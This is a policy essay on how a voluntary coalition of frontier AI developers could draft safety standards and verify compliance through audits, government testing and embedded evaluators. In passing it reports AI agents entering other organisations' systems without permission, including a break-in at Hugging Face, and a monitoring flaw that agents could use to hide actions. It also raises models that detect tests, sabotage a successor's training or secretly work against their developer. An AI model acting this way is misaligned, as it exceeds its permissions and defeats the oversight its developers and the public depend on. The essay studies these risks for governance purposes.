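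Members can also pack a vote. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a model safety code that many state and local governments adopt. They recruited 230 people to join the association that writes the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. The association found that the steel makers had got round its rules without breaking them. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust judgment against one of the steel companies. The Harbour Group has a fixed list of thirteen members, which makes packing harder, but a developer could still fund a friendly organisation and propose it for membership.

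The published text should state what the members have promised and when those promises take effect. The White House Accord at first stated neither. Its signatories later agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, four months after the companies signed, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Even a precise text can lose force if each company issues its own interpretation, so a coalition needs somebody who can answer questions about what it means.

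Revising a standard brings back all the earlier problems, usually with fewer people watching. Mueller and Yoo note that detailed specifications give developers clearer guidance but go out of date sooner. The Harbour Group could keep the main duties in a text that only the full membership can change, and put the test tasks and numerical limits in an annex that a technical committee updates. The committee could then keep up with new models, but it could also quietly make the test easier, so it should have to publish and explain every change.

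### Turning a promise into a requirement

According to BetaKit's summary, the companies that signed the Paris Call promised to permit "some independent testing". To make such a promise checkable, the Harbour Group has to decide which models it covers, what the tester can use, how long the test lasts, what becomes public and who pays.

The group could write a set of cyberattack tasks and apply the standard to any model that solves clearly more of them than the developer's last tested model. A list of named models or a fixed threshold for training computation would soon be out of date. Comparing each model with the last *tested* one stops a developer from avoiding the rule through a series of small improvements. The developer would run these tasks itself, so outsiders need to be able to repeat them after release to catch a false score.

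The tester needs the version of the model that customers will get, with the same tools, such as a web browser and the ability to run code. It also needs a copy without the filters that block dangerous requests, because attackers may find a way past them. Anthropic has promised to go further and give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A coalition that demanded permanent access from every member at the start would probably lose some of them.

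A short phrase can change what a standard requires. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that developers share their models with a new standards body "up to 30 days before release", as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). If a standard used those words, a developer could comply by handing over its model the evening before release. The standard needs a minimum notice period, which should restart if the developer makes the model much more capable during the test.

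The tester should write the public summary. A developer has a fair reason to remove instructions that would help attackers, but the summary should show that something was removed. A tester that depends on the developer for its next contract may hesitate to criticise it, so the developer could pay a fixed fee to the group, which would then choose the tester.

The requirement might then read:

1. This rule covers any model that solves at least five percentage points more of the group's cyberattack tasks than the developer's last tested model. A developer that has never had a test submits its most capable model.
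2. The developer gives the tester the release version, with its normal tools, and a copy without safety filters.
3. The tester has both for at least 20 working days before release. A further gain of five points restarts the count.
4. The tester publishes a summary on the day of release. The developer may delete instructions that would help attackers, and the summary marks each deletion.
5. The developer pays a fixed fee to the group, which chooses the tester.

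An outsider could judge from a few records whether a company had done this. But the group would also need enough testers. If six developers each submitted three models a year, the tests would take 360 working days, which is too much for one team. Two teams could manage if the models arrived evenly, but if three developers planned releases for the same month, one would have to wait and would have a good excuse to demand an exemption.

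The rule has two larger gaps. First, it does not cover accidents during development. The group might add a shorter test before a developer uses a model internally, and rules for isolating models during testing. Second, it lets a developer release a model that did badly on the tests, as long as the summary is public. To stop such a release, the members would have to agree on how much danger is too much, which is much harder than agreeing on a procedure. They might sensibly adopt the procedure first and use its results to debate the limit.

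### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best-documented attempt to draft such rules by a deadline. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before developers' duties took effect. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, opened the process on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, companies that build on their models, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations.

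The participants joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with identifying serious risks, reducing them by technical means and managing them inside a company. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. Developers could comment on the drafts but did not write them. The Harbour Group could copy this arrangement without any legal power.

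| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | An outline with many open questions. Large-scale discrimination was among the risks that developers would have to assess. |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | More detailed measures |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Discrimination moved to a list of risks for developers to consider. |
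| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 12 commitments in three separate chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and, because of Christmas, a little under four on the second. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that the model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs had a practical reason to hold these workshops, since only the developers knew what some measures would involve. But the workshops also gave the companies that would have to follow the code a better chance to change it than most other participants had.

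The text narrowed in some places during drafting. The final safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other serious risks, but they have more discretion over those. Discrimination is not among the four, which some civil society organisations saw as a retreat but which made the chapter easier for developers to accept. The number of commitments also fell from 18 to 12, partly because drafters merged overlapping ones. A shorter list can be an improvement, so the drop does not measure how much the code lost.

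Much of the final code is precise. A developer that learns of a serious incident involving its model must send a first report within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, and within 15 days if it seriously harmed someone's health. The code also requires independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The shortage of testers in the Harbour Group's example would therefore be a valid ground for exemption under the code, at least until more testers set up in business.

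The chairs finished the code after a little over nine months of drafting, about ten weeks late but 23 days before the duties began. Twenty-six companies signed the whole code at first, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed nothing. Dividing the code into chapters let xAI accept the safety rules while rejecting those on copyright, which is useful to a coalition mainly concerned with safety. But many of the 26 are small companies whose models the safety chapter does not cover.

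The AI Act influenced the drafting of the code as well as the signatures. It set the subject and the deadline, and the Commission ran the process. The code shows that a thousand people can help produce a detailed text on frontier AI in under a year, but they might not have done so without a law.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

American developers are planning a body that would write standards without such a law. The idea was already public in June 2026. At the G7 summit in Évian, AI executives offered to share some of the work of oversight through common standards, and Hassabis asked for a body led by the United States in cooperation with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

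Hassabis set out the details on 14 July. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a body, funded by developers, that would examine their most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the models became too dangerous. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea (Fortune, 2026). Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block dangerous models from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

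For a time the American government seemed likely to take part. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The administration drafted an executive order, but it stalled. A Chinese account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards before the government acted further.

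On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A claim that it has already launched conflicts with these better-sourced reports, in which a working group was still considering who might lead it and had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

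The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. 李 adds that it would spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made. This could be its most useful task, because many existing pledges are too vague to check. But Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have.

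FINRA is therefore a misleading model. US law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry, and a federal agency can overrule it. Without government backing, the Authority would be funded like FINRA but lack most of what makes FINRA effective. The Authority would also differ from a time-limited multistakeholder coalition, since its founders are all companies and none of the reports mentions an end date.

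The Authority's membership is unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably not be part of the first round of evaluations, but the standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. The Authority would choose the benchmarks for deciding when that happens. Three companies could therefore set the threshold at which the standards apply to their competitors, and some people in the industry fear that developers of open models would have little say in it. A voluntary body could not force those developers to comply, but customers or governments might come to require its certificate as a condition of doing business.

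The working group also disagrees about whether the Authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but ETV Bharat reports doubts in the industry about its expertise and funding. Some in the working group want to add to the Center's tests. A second tester could catch problems the first missed, but if the two used different methods, a developer might publicise whichever result it preferred.

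### Who should write the rules

Mueller and Yoo make the most careful case for leaving standard-setting to private bodies. They argue that critics should compare private standards with ordinary legislation, the real alternative, rather than with a perfect regulator that does not exist, though they do not claim that private standards are ideal. Standards bodies can draw on the people who know the technology, revise a text without waiting for a parliament, and apply it across borders. Companies can also try out competing standards and learn which works best.

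The bodies Mueller and Yoo have in mind, however, reach agreement through open procedures, and many include academics and civil society organisations as well as companies. The argument is much less persuasive for three developers that agree on a text among themselves. Mueller and Yoo also accept that standards are not binding and that the companies under scrutiny can steer the process towards their own interests. They think good institutional design and government support can keep these problems manageable. Competition between standards may be a bigger problem for AI safety than they suggest. A company that picks a bad standard for ordinary software mostly hurts itself, but a developer that picks the easiest safety test puts other people at risk.

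Brookings wants governments to accept the executives' offer, but with government and civil society included in the process and with enforceable results. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," the article argues. This is overstated, because companies follow many voluntary technical standards to make their products work together. The objection is much stronger for safety rules, because a developer may gain customers by skipping a safety test, while a phone maker that ignores a charging standard immediately loses them.

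One of Brookings' models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in July 1989 as a time-limited coalition to write standards against money laundering. The task force published 40 recommendations after about nine months, and for its first 30 years it had fixed terms that its members had to renew. But those members were governments, which could turn the recommendations into law at home. Much of what Brookings wants from AI standards also concerns fair competition, such as smaller firms' access to computing power. If a coalition covered competition as well as safety, the largest developers would have another reason not to join.

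AI Central argues that the White House Accord is a case of regulatory capture. All six signatories already had the internal controls it describes, and its text mentions that governments might later turn those controls into law. If they did, the signatories would have written rules that cost them almost nothing, while smaller companies would have to build the same departments from scratch. The newsletter is openly hostile to the large developers, and its argument does not show that they intended this. But the danger it identifies is real for any coalition, because the quickest way to reach agreement is to copy what the leaders already do, which burdens everyone else.

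A coalition can limit that danger by tying duties to what a model can do, regardless of the company's size. Under the Harbour Group's rule, a start-up with a weak model would still have to submit it once, so an exemption for models below a certain score would be fairer. Fees that rise with revenue would also help. But a small company with a very dangerous model should still have to test it, even if this makes it harder for the company to compete with the leaders.

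Meta opposes this approach. Zuckerberg has argued that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, without a private or public body governing the industry. This would preserve competition and avoid governance by a committee of rivals, but it does not account for people hurt by a product they never bought. Meta did sign the White House Accord, so its opposition is not absolute. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer that signed both the EU code and the Paris Call, has called this kind of cooperation among the leading companies a cartel.

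### What competitors may agree

The word "cartel" is partly an insult and partly a legal claim. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or sharing out customers, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety standards normally fall under this rule. If the six developers in the Harbour Group agree on how to report an accident, each can still choose its own prices, products and release dates.

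Sharing warnings carries fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies announced that companies could normally exchange technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that policy a useful model for AI, but notes that it covered technical details, such as the signs of an attack, and does not necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates.

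A joint slowdown is much riskier because competitors would be agreeing to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it that way under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Good motives may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh the argument, saying Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who claim that competition itself makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

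The Harbour Group's test lies between these cases. It delays each release by at least 20 working days, but it does not set a common release date or limit what anybody can build, and a developer can submit its model earlier to avoid losing time. The group would be safer under competition law if each developer decided alone when to submit, if the tester kept those plans from rivals, and if non-members could use the same test on equal terms. Similarly, European competition guidelines normally allow a standard if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, everyone has fair access to the result and nobody has to comply. The last condition suits a voluntary coalition, but it rules out the commitment to comply that would make the coalition most useful.

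American officials have not been sympathetic to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies would be trying to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under the previous administration, said that genuine cooperation on safety does not need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. These statements make it harder for companies to blame antitrust law when they fail to share incident reports, but companies that want to slow development together can take much less reassurance from them.

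Developers can reduce the antitrust uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable review would not stop a private lawsuit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that plaintiffs have already sued four of Meta's rivals with an argument that resembles Zuckerberg's reasons for refusing to coordinate. Holland & Knight thinks existing laws that protect joint research offer only partial cover. A developer can still slow down on its own, since the Sherman Act's ban on such restraints applies to agreements. Congress could also authorise or require a joint slowdown. A coalition would do well to keep its testing rules in a separate text from any promise about the pace of development, so that a lawsuit over the pace does not also end the tests.

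### Formal standards bodies and government institutes

The texts that members agree on fastest tend to be the least precise. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles, and the negotiations took about two months (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". That wording is too imprecise to test a company against, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

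| Text | Time to agree | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House Principles | About 2 months | Ten general principles |
| Paris Call | Under 5 months after Évian | Mostly general, with a firmer promise on shutdown |
| EU code of practice | Just over 9 months | Detailed measures and reporting deadlines |
| New ISO standard | Up to 36 months by default | Usually detailed enough for an auditor |

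The EU code is an exception because it is nearly as detailed as a formal standard but took about a quarter of the time that ISO allows. The Commission's staff and the approaching legal duties surely helped. To get both speed and the wider acceptance of an ISO standard, a coalition could write a first version quickly, test it on a few models and then submit it to ISO, which has a fast-track procedure for existing standards.

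Government safety institutes could supply the technical content. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the plans of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute wants to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to impose requirements. It has tested frontier models for three years and does not sell any, so it combines knowledge with independence better than most possible drafters. But it relies on developers' goodwill for much of its access, which could make it reluctant to write a test they would strongly oppose.

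Australia plans to divide the work differently. Under a November 2026 proposal, its safety institute would provide expertise and a new regulator would enforce the rules (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). The government has yet to decide which models the rules would cover. In the same month, experts advising California's governor recommended that the state, rather than companies, set the minimum that every developer must meet (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). In both places, a coalition's text could still serve as a draft, but the coalition would lose control over what happened to it.

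Britain may try something closer to the Harbour Group. The National reports that the government wants to use its G20 presidency to form a "regulatory coalition of the willing" on AI. If Britain's institute has tested practices ready by then, they will probably become the first draft, and countries that want something stricter or looser will have to argue for changes.

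## How compliance is checked without an inspector

Once a coalition has agreed on a standard, someone has to check whether developers follow it. A voluntary coalition can check only what its members let it see, unlike a food inspector, who can enter a kitchen against the owner's wishes. The Harbour Group's rule gives a tester 20 working days with each new model, but a developer could prevent the test by not handing the model over. The table starts with the method that relies most on developers' own claims.

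| Method | What it can observe | What it misses | Who can refuse or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Anything the developer knows | What the developer leaves out or never looked for | The developer |
| Public scorecards | Published policies and answers to surveys | Conduct that leaves no public trace | Nobody, though a developer can decline to answer |
| Tests by a government institute | How a model behaves in the tests | Models the developer does not submit, and usually the company's own use of them | The developer or the government |
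| External audits | Whether agreed controls exist and work | Risks outside the agreed scope | The developer, if it hires the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal use, records and staff | Whatever the contract excludes or the team has no time for | The developer |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee happens to see | Problems that nobody notices or dares to report | Nobody reliably, though a developer can frighten its staff |

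### Reports and scorecards

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they sometimes publish embarrassing facts about them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. But outsiders can't tell how many similar cases the companies missed or kept secret.

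A coalition can make such reports more useful by giving every member the same form, because readers notice an empty box more easily than a missing paragraph. It can also ask a named executive to sign each report. A false public statement may then lead to consumer-protection action, so the signatory has a reason to check the report first.

Scorecards compare developers with one another, and no developer can fire the people who write them. But they often depend on what developers report about themselves. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked companies whether outsiders had tested their models before release. OpenAI answered that it had given early versions of its o3 model, as well as candidates for release, to the American and British government institutes and three independent groups (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). It added that it reports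 their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

OpenAI therefore decided which findings were relevant, and anyone scoring it on outside testing had to rely partly on its account. The scorer could ask the testers, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from answering. Scores for how well companies keep their promises have the same weakness. Scorecards can also reward paperwork, since it is easier to award points for a long safety policy than for a company's quiet decision not to build a dangerous model.

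### Tests by government institutes

A government institute can examine the model itself, and it has no commercial reason to please the developer. But Britain's institute relies on goodwill for much of its access, and American testing is also voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to prepare a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. They finished it by 1 August and briefed selected companies a few days later, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The government kept the text private. Semafor pointed out that a company outside the briefing might have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without having seen its rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

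It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to answer them and because some concern weapons. But the government could publish which models it reviews, how long a review takes and what happens after a bad result without revealing any questions. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge what taking part in a review means.

The institute's own government can also put pressure on it. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the American testing centre to report to it informally. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. A government may want lenient tests for companies it hopes will outsell foreign rivals, or harsh tests for a company it is quarrelling with. A coalition of several governments could partly remedy this by having two countries' institutes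 test the same model and share the results with all members, so that neither government could suppress a finding alone.

Even an independent institute may see too little if it gets the model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

- A model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
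- Much of the risk depends on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors every place where it runs.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual.

Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during development, which supports Apollo's first point. Some outside testing starts earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. This gives testers more time to find problems, but it does not show them how the company uses the model internally.

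### The White House Accord

The most prominent promise of outside checking in AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and senior executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The American administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the Accord is not limited to hypothetical machines smarter than people. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

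They committed their companies to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
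4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. No civil society organisation signed, so only the government will have the job of speaking for the public at those meetings, and its president told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

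The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it names no auditors, sets no rules on their qualifications or independence, and specifies no testing method. It also puts no agency in charge and includes no penalties. The companies don't have to publish the audits, so the public may hear only that a company has passed. The National Law Review still considers the general design promising, since banks and other regulated businesses have long used it. The board committee could be the most useful layer because directors, unlike auditors, can delay a product. But the Accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

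The promises had no deadlines for the first two months. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement on the results. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for those controls are due, each company "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

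These dates make the Accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask each company whom it hired. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the deadline is for hiring an auditor and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company that hired a firm for one week to review one policy document would arguably have met the December deadline. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so a company may sign a contract for an audit before it has decided what standards the auditor should apply.

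### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under the Accord, companies can choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that reports serious problems may lose the client. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects the work to last another five years. If a critical report has a 50 percent chance of ending the contract, reporting the problem costs the auditor an expected $5 million. Suppose also that outsiders would discover a cover-up only 5 percent of the time, and that discovery would cost the auditor $40 million in lost business. The expected cost of a cover-up is then $2 million, so the auditor does better financially by keeping quiet.

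A coalition can change both figures. If it chooses and pays the auditor, the developer cannot take the work away, so honesty costs the auditor nothing. If somebody repeats one audit in five, and a repeat always exposes a cover-up, the expected cost of lying rises to at least $8 million. With these invented numbers, either change is enough to make honesty more profitable than lying.

Careful auditors have a reason to want such rules, because a developer that wants only a certificate will buy the cheapest one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from rivals who undercut them.

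The best evidence that better incentives work comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required its most polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year trial there with 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

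- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors invented them. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the false reports probably had more to do with incentives than with a few dishonest people.

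The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the largest cuts came from the worst polluters. Because the new system made all its changes at once, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, and the remedy is easy to copy. Under the Harbour Group's rule, developers already neither choose nor pay their testers. The group could also repeat one test in five, which would add about 72 working days to the 360 that its tests take each year. If a tester hid problems in five reports, there would then be a 67 percent chance that at least one of those tests was repeated. Repeating a test may even be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and give it to another tester a month later, whereas smoke disperses and can't be measured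 again.

Other parts of the Gujarat trial don't transfer well to AI. Everyone there knew what to measure and what the limit was, so a second reading could show that the first was wrong. AI auditors have no agreed limit and often no agreed way to measure, so two of them may honestly disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. If only two teams are capable, the choice is between those two, and one may already work for the developer.

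The regulator in Gujarat also had legal powers, including the power to close a plant. The worst polluters therefore faced consequences when auditors reported honestly, which probably explains much of the fall in emissions. A voluntary coalition could copy the trial's audits and get honest reports, but it would have to rely on publicity, customers or governments to make developers act on them. It is therefore more likely to reproduce the trial's improvement in honesty than its reduction in harm.

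### Working controls and safe models

Even an honest audit can check the wrong thing. Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer monitors its AI agents, that staff read every alert within an hour and that the board gets a monthly summary. This is good evidence that the company runs its controls properly, but it doesn't show how often the agents try to do something dangerous, or whether the monitor would detect a trick that its designers had not thought of.

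In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI monitored its agents would have passed the company despite this weakness.

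Evidence about the model itself is harder to get. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000. A tester who runs 300 tasks has a 74 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 3,000 tasks, that chance falls to 5 percent. But if customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will still do something dangerous about 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is false if it recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

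Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to connect the two kinds of evidence. The developer makes specific claims about safety, and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute each one and publishes the result. "Our monitor catches agents that try to copy themselves to another computer" is a better claim than "We monitor our agents" because a single undetected copy would refute it. A long search that finds no such copy supports the claim without proving it. The evaluator needs extensive access for that search, which two developers have promised to provide.

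### The promise of lasting access

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. An evaluator inside the company could watch training, talk to staff and see how employees use a model months before its release.

Developers had already experimented with deeper access. From February 2026, METR assessed the risks of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR could also state that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

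The terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI were stricter in that respect. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for about three weeks. Both researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and they used OpenAI's computers. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

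Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator after the September pledges. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation fee if it upsets Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

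In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. This is much closer to what Amodei promised, but six people can read only a small part of what a large developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

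OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model for good results) and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

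Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer pilot. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

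OpenAI presented these agreements as carrying out its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and is glad OpenAI chose capable evaluators without being forced to. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each organisation gets only the access its assessment needs. He hopes OpenAI will treat them as a first step.

By early December 2026, both companies had begun to do what they promised. Anthropic had gone further on access, but a business relationship compromised its first choice of evaluator. OpenAI had chosen evaluators with fewer obvious conflicts but kept tighter control over what they could see. Neither arrangement gives evaluators the right to stay if the developer wants them to leave.

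Companies also reasonably worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it unusually well placed to compare them but would also make a leak unusually damaging. A coalition could set common confidentiality rules, so that evaluators don't have to negotiate them separately with every developer. It could also let an evaluator announce that a developer had ended its access early, so that the developer could not do so secretly.

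### Employees who speak out

Employees can reveal things the developer has kept from every outside tester. They see rushed decisions and ignored warnings, which seldom appear in official records, and nobody has to commission them to look. But each employee sees only part of the company, and may misunderstand it or have a grudge.

They also risk their careers and savings. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Governments also promised confidential channels in the Paris Call.

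A coalition can ask its members to give up the contracts that keep employees silent, though it cannot protect an employee from dismissal. Compliance would be easy to check, because a member could publish its standard employment and severance agreements, and any employee could point out a version that differs. The Harbour Group could also name a person outside the companies to receive reports.

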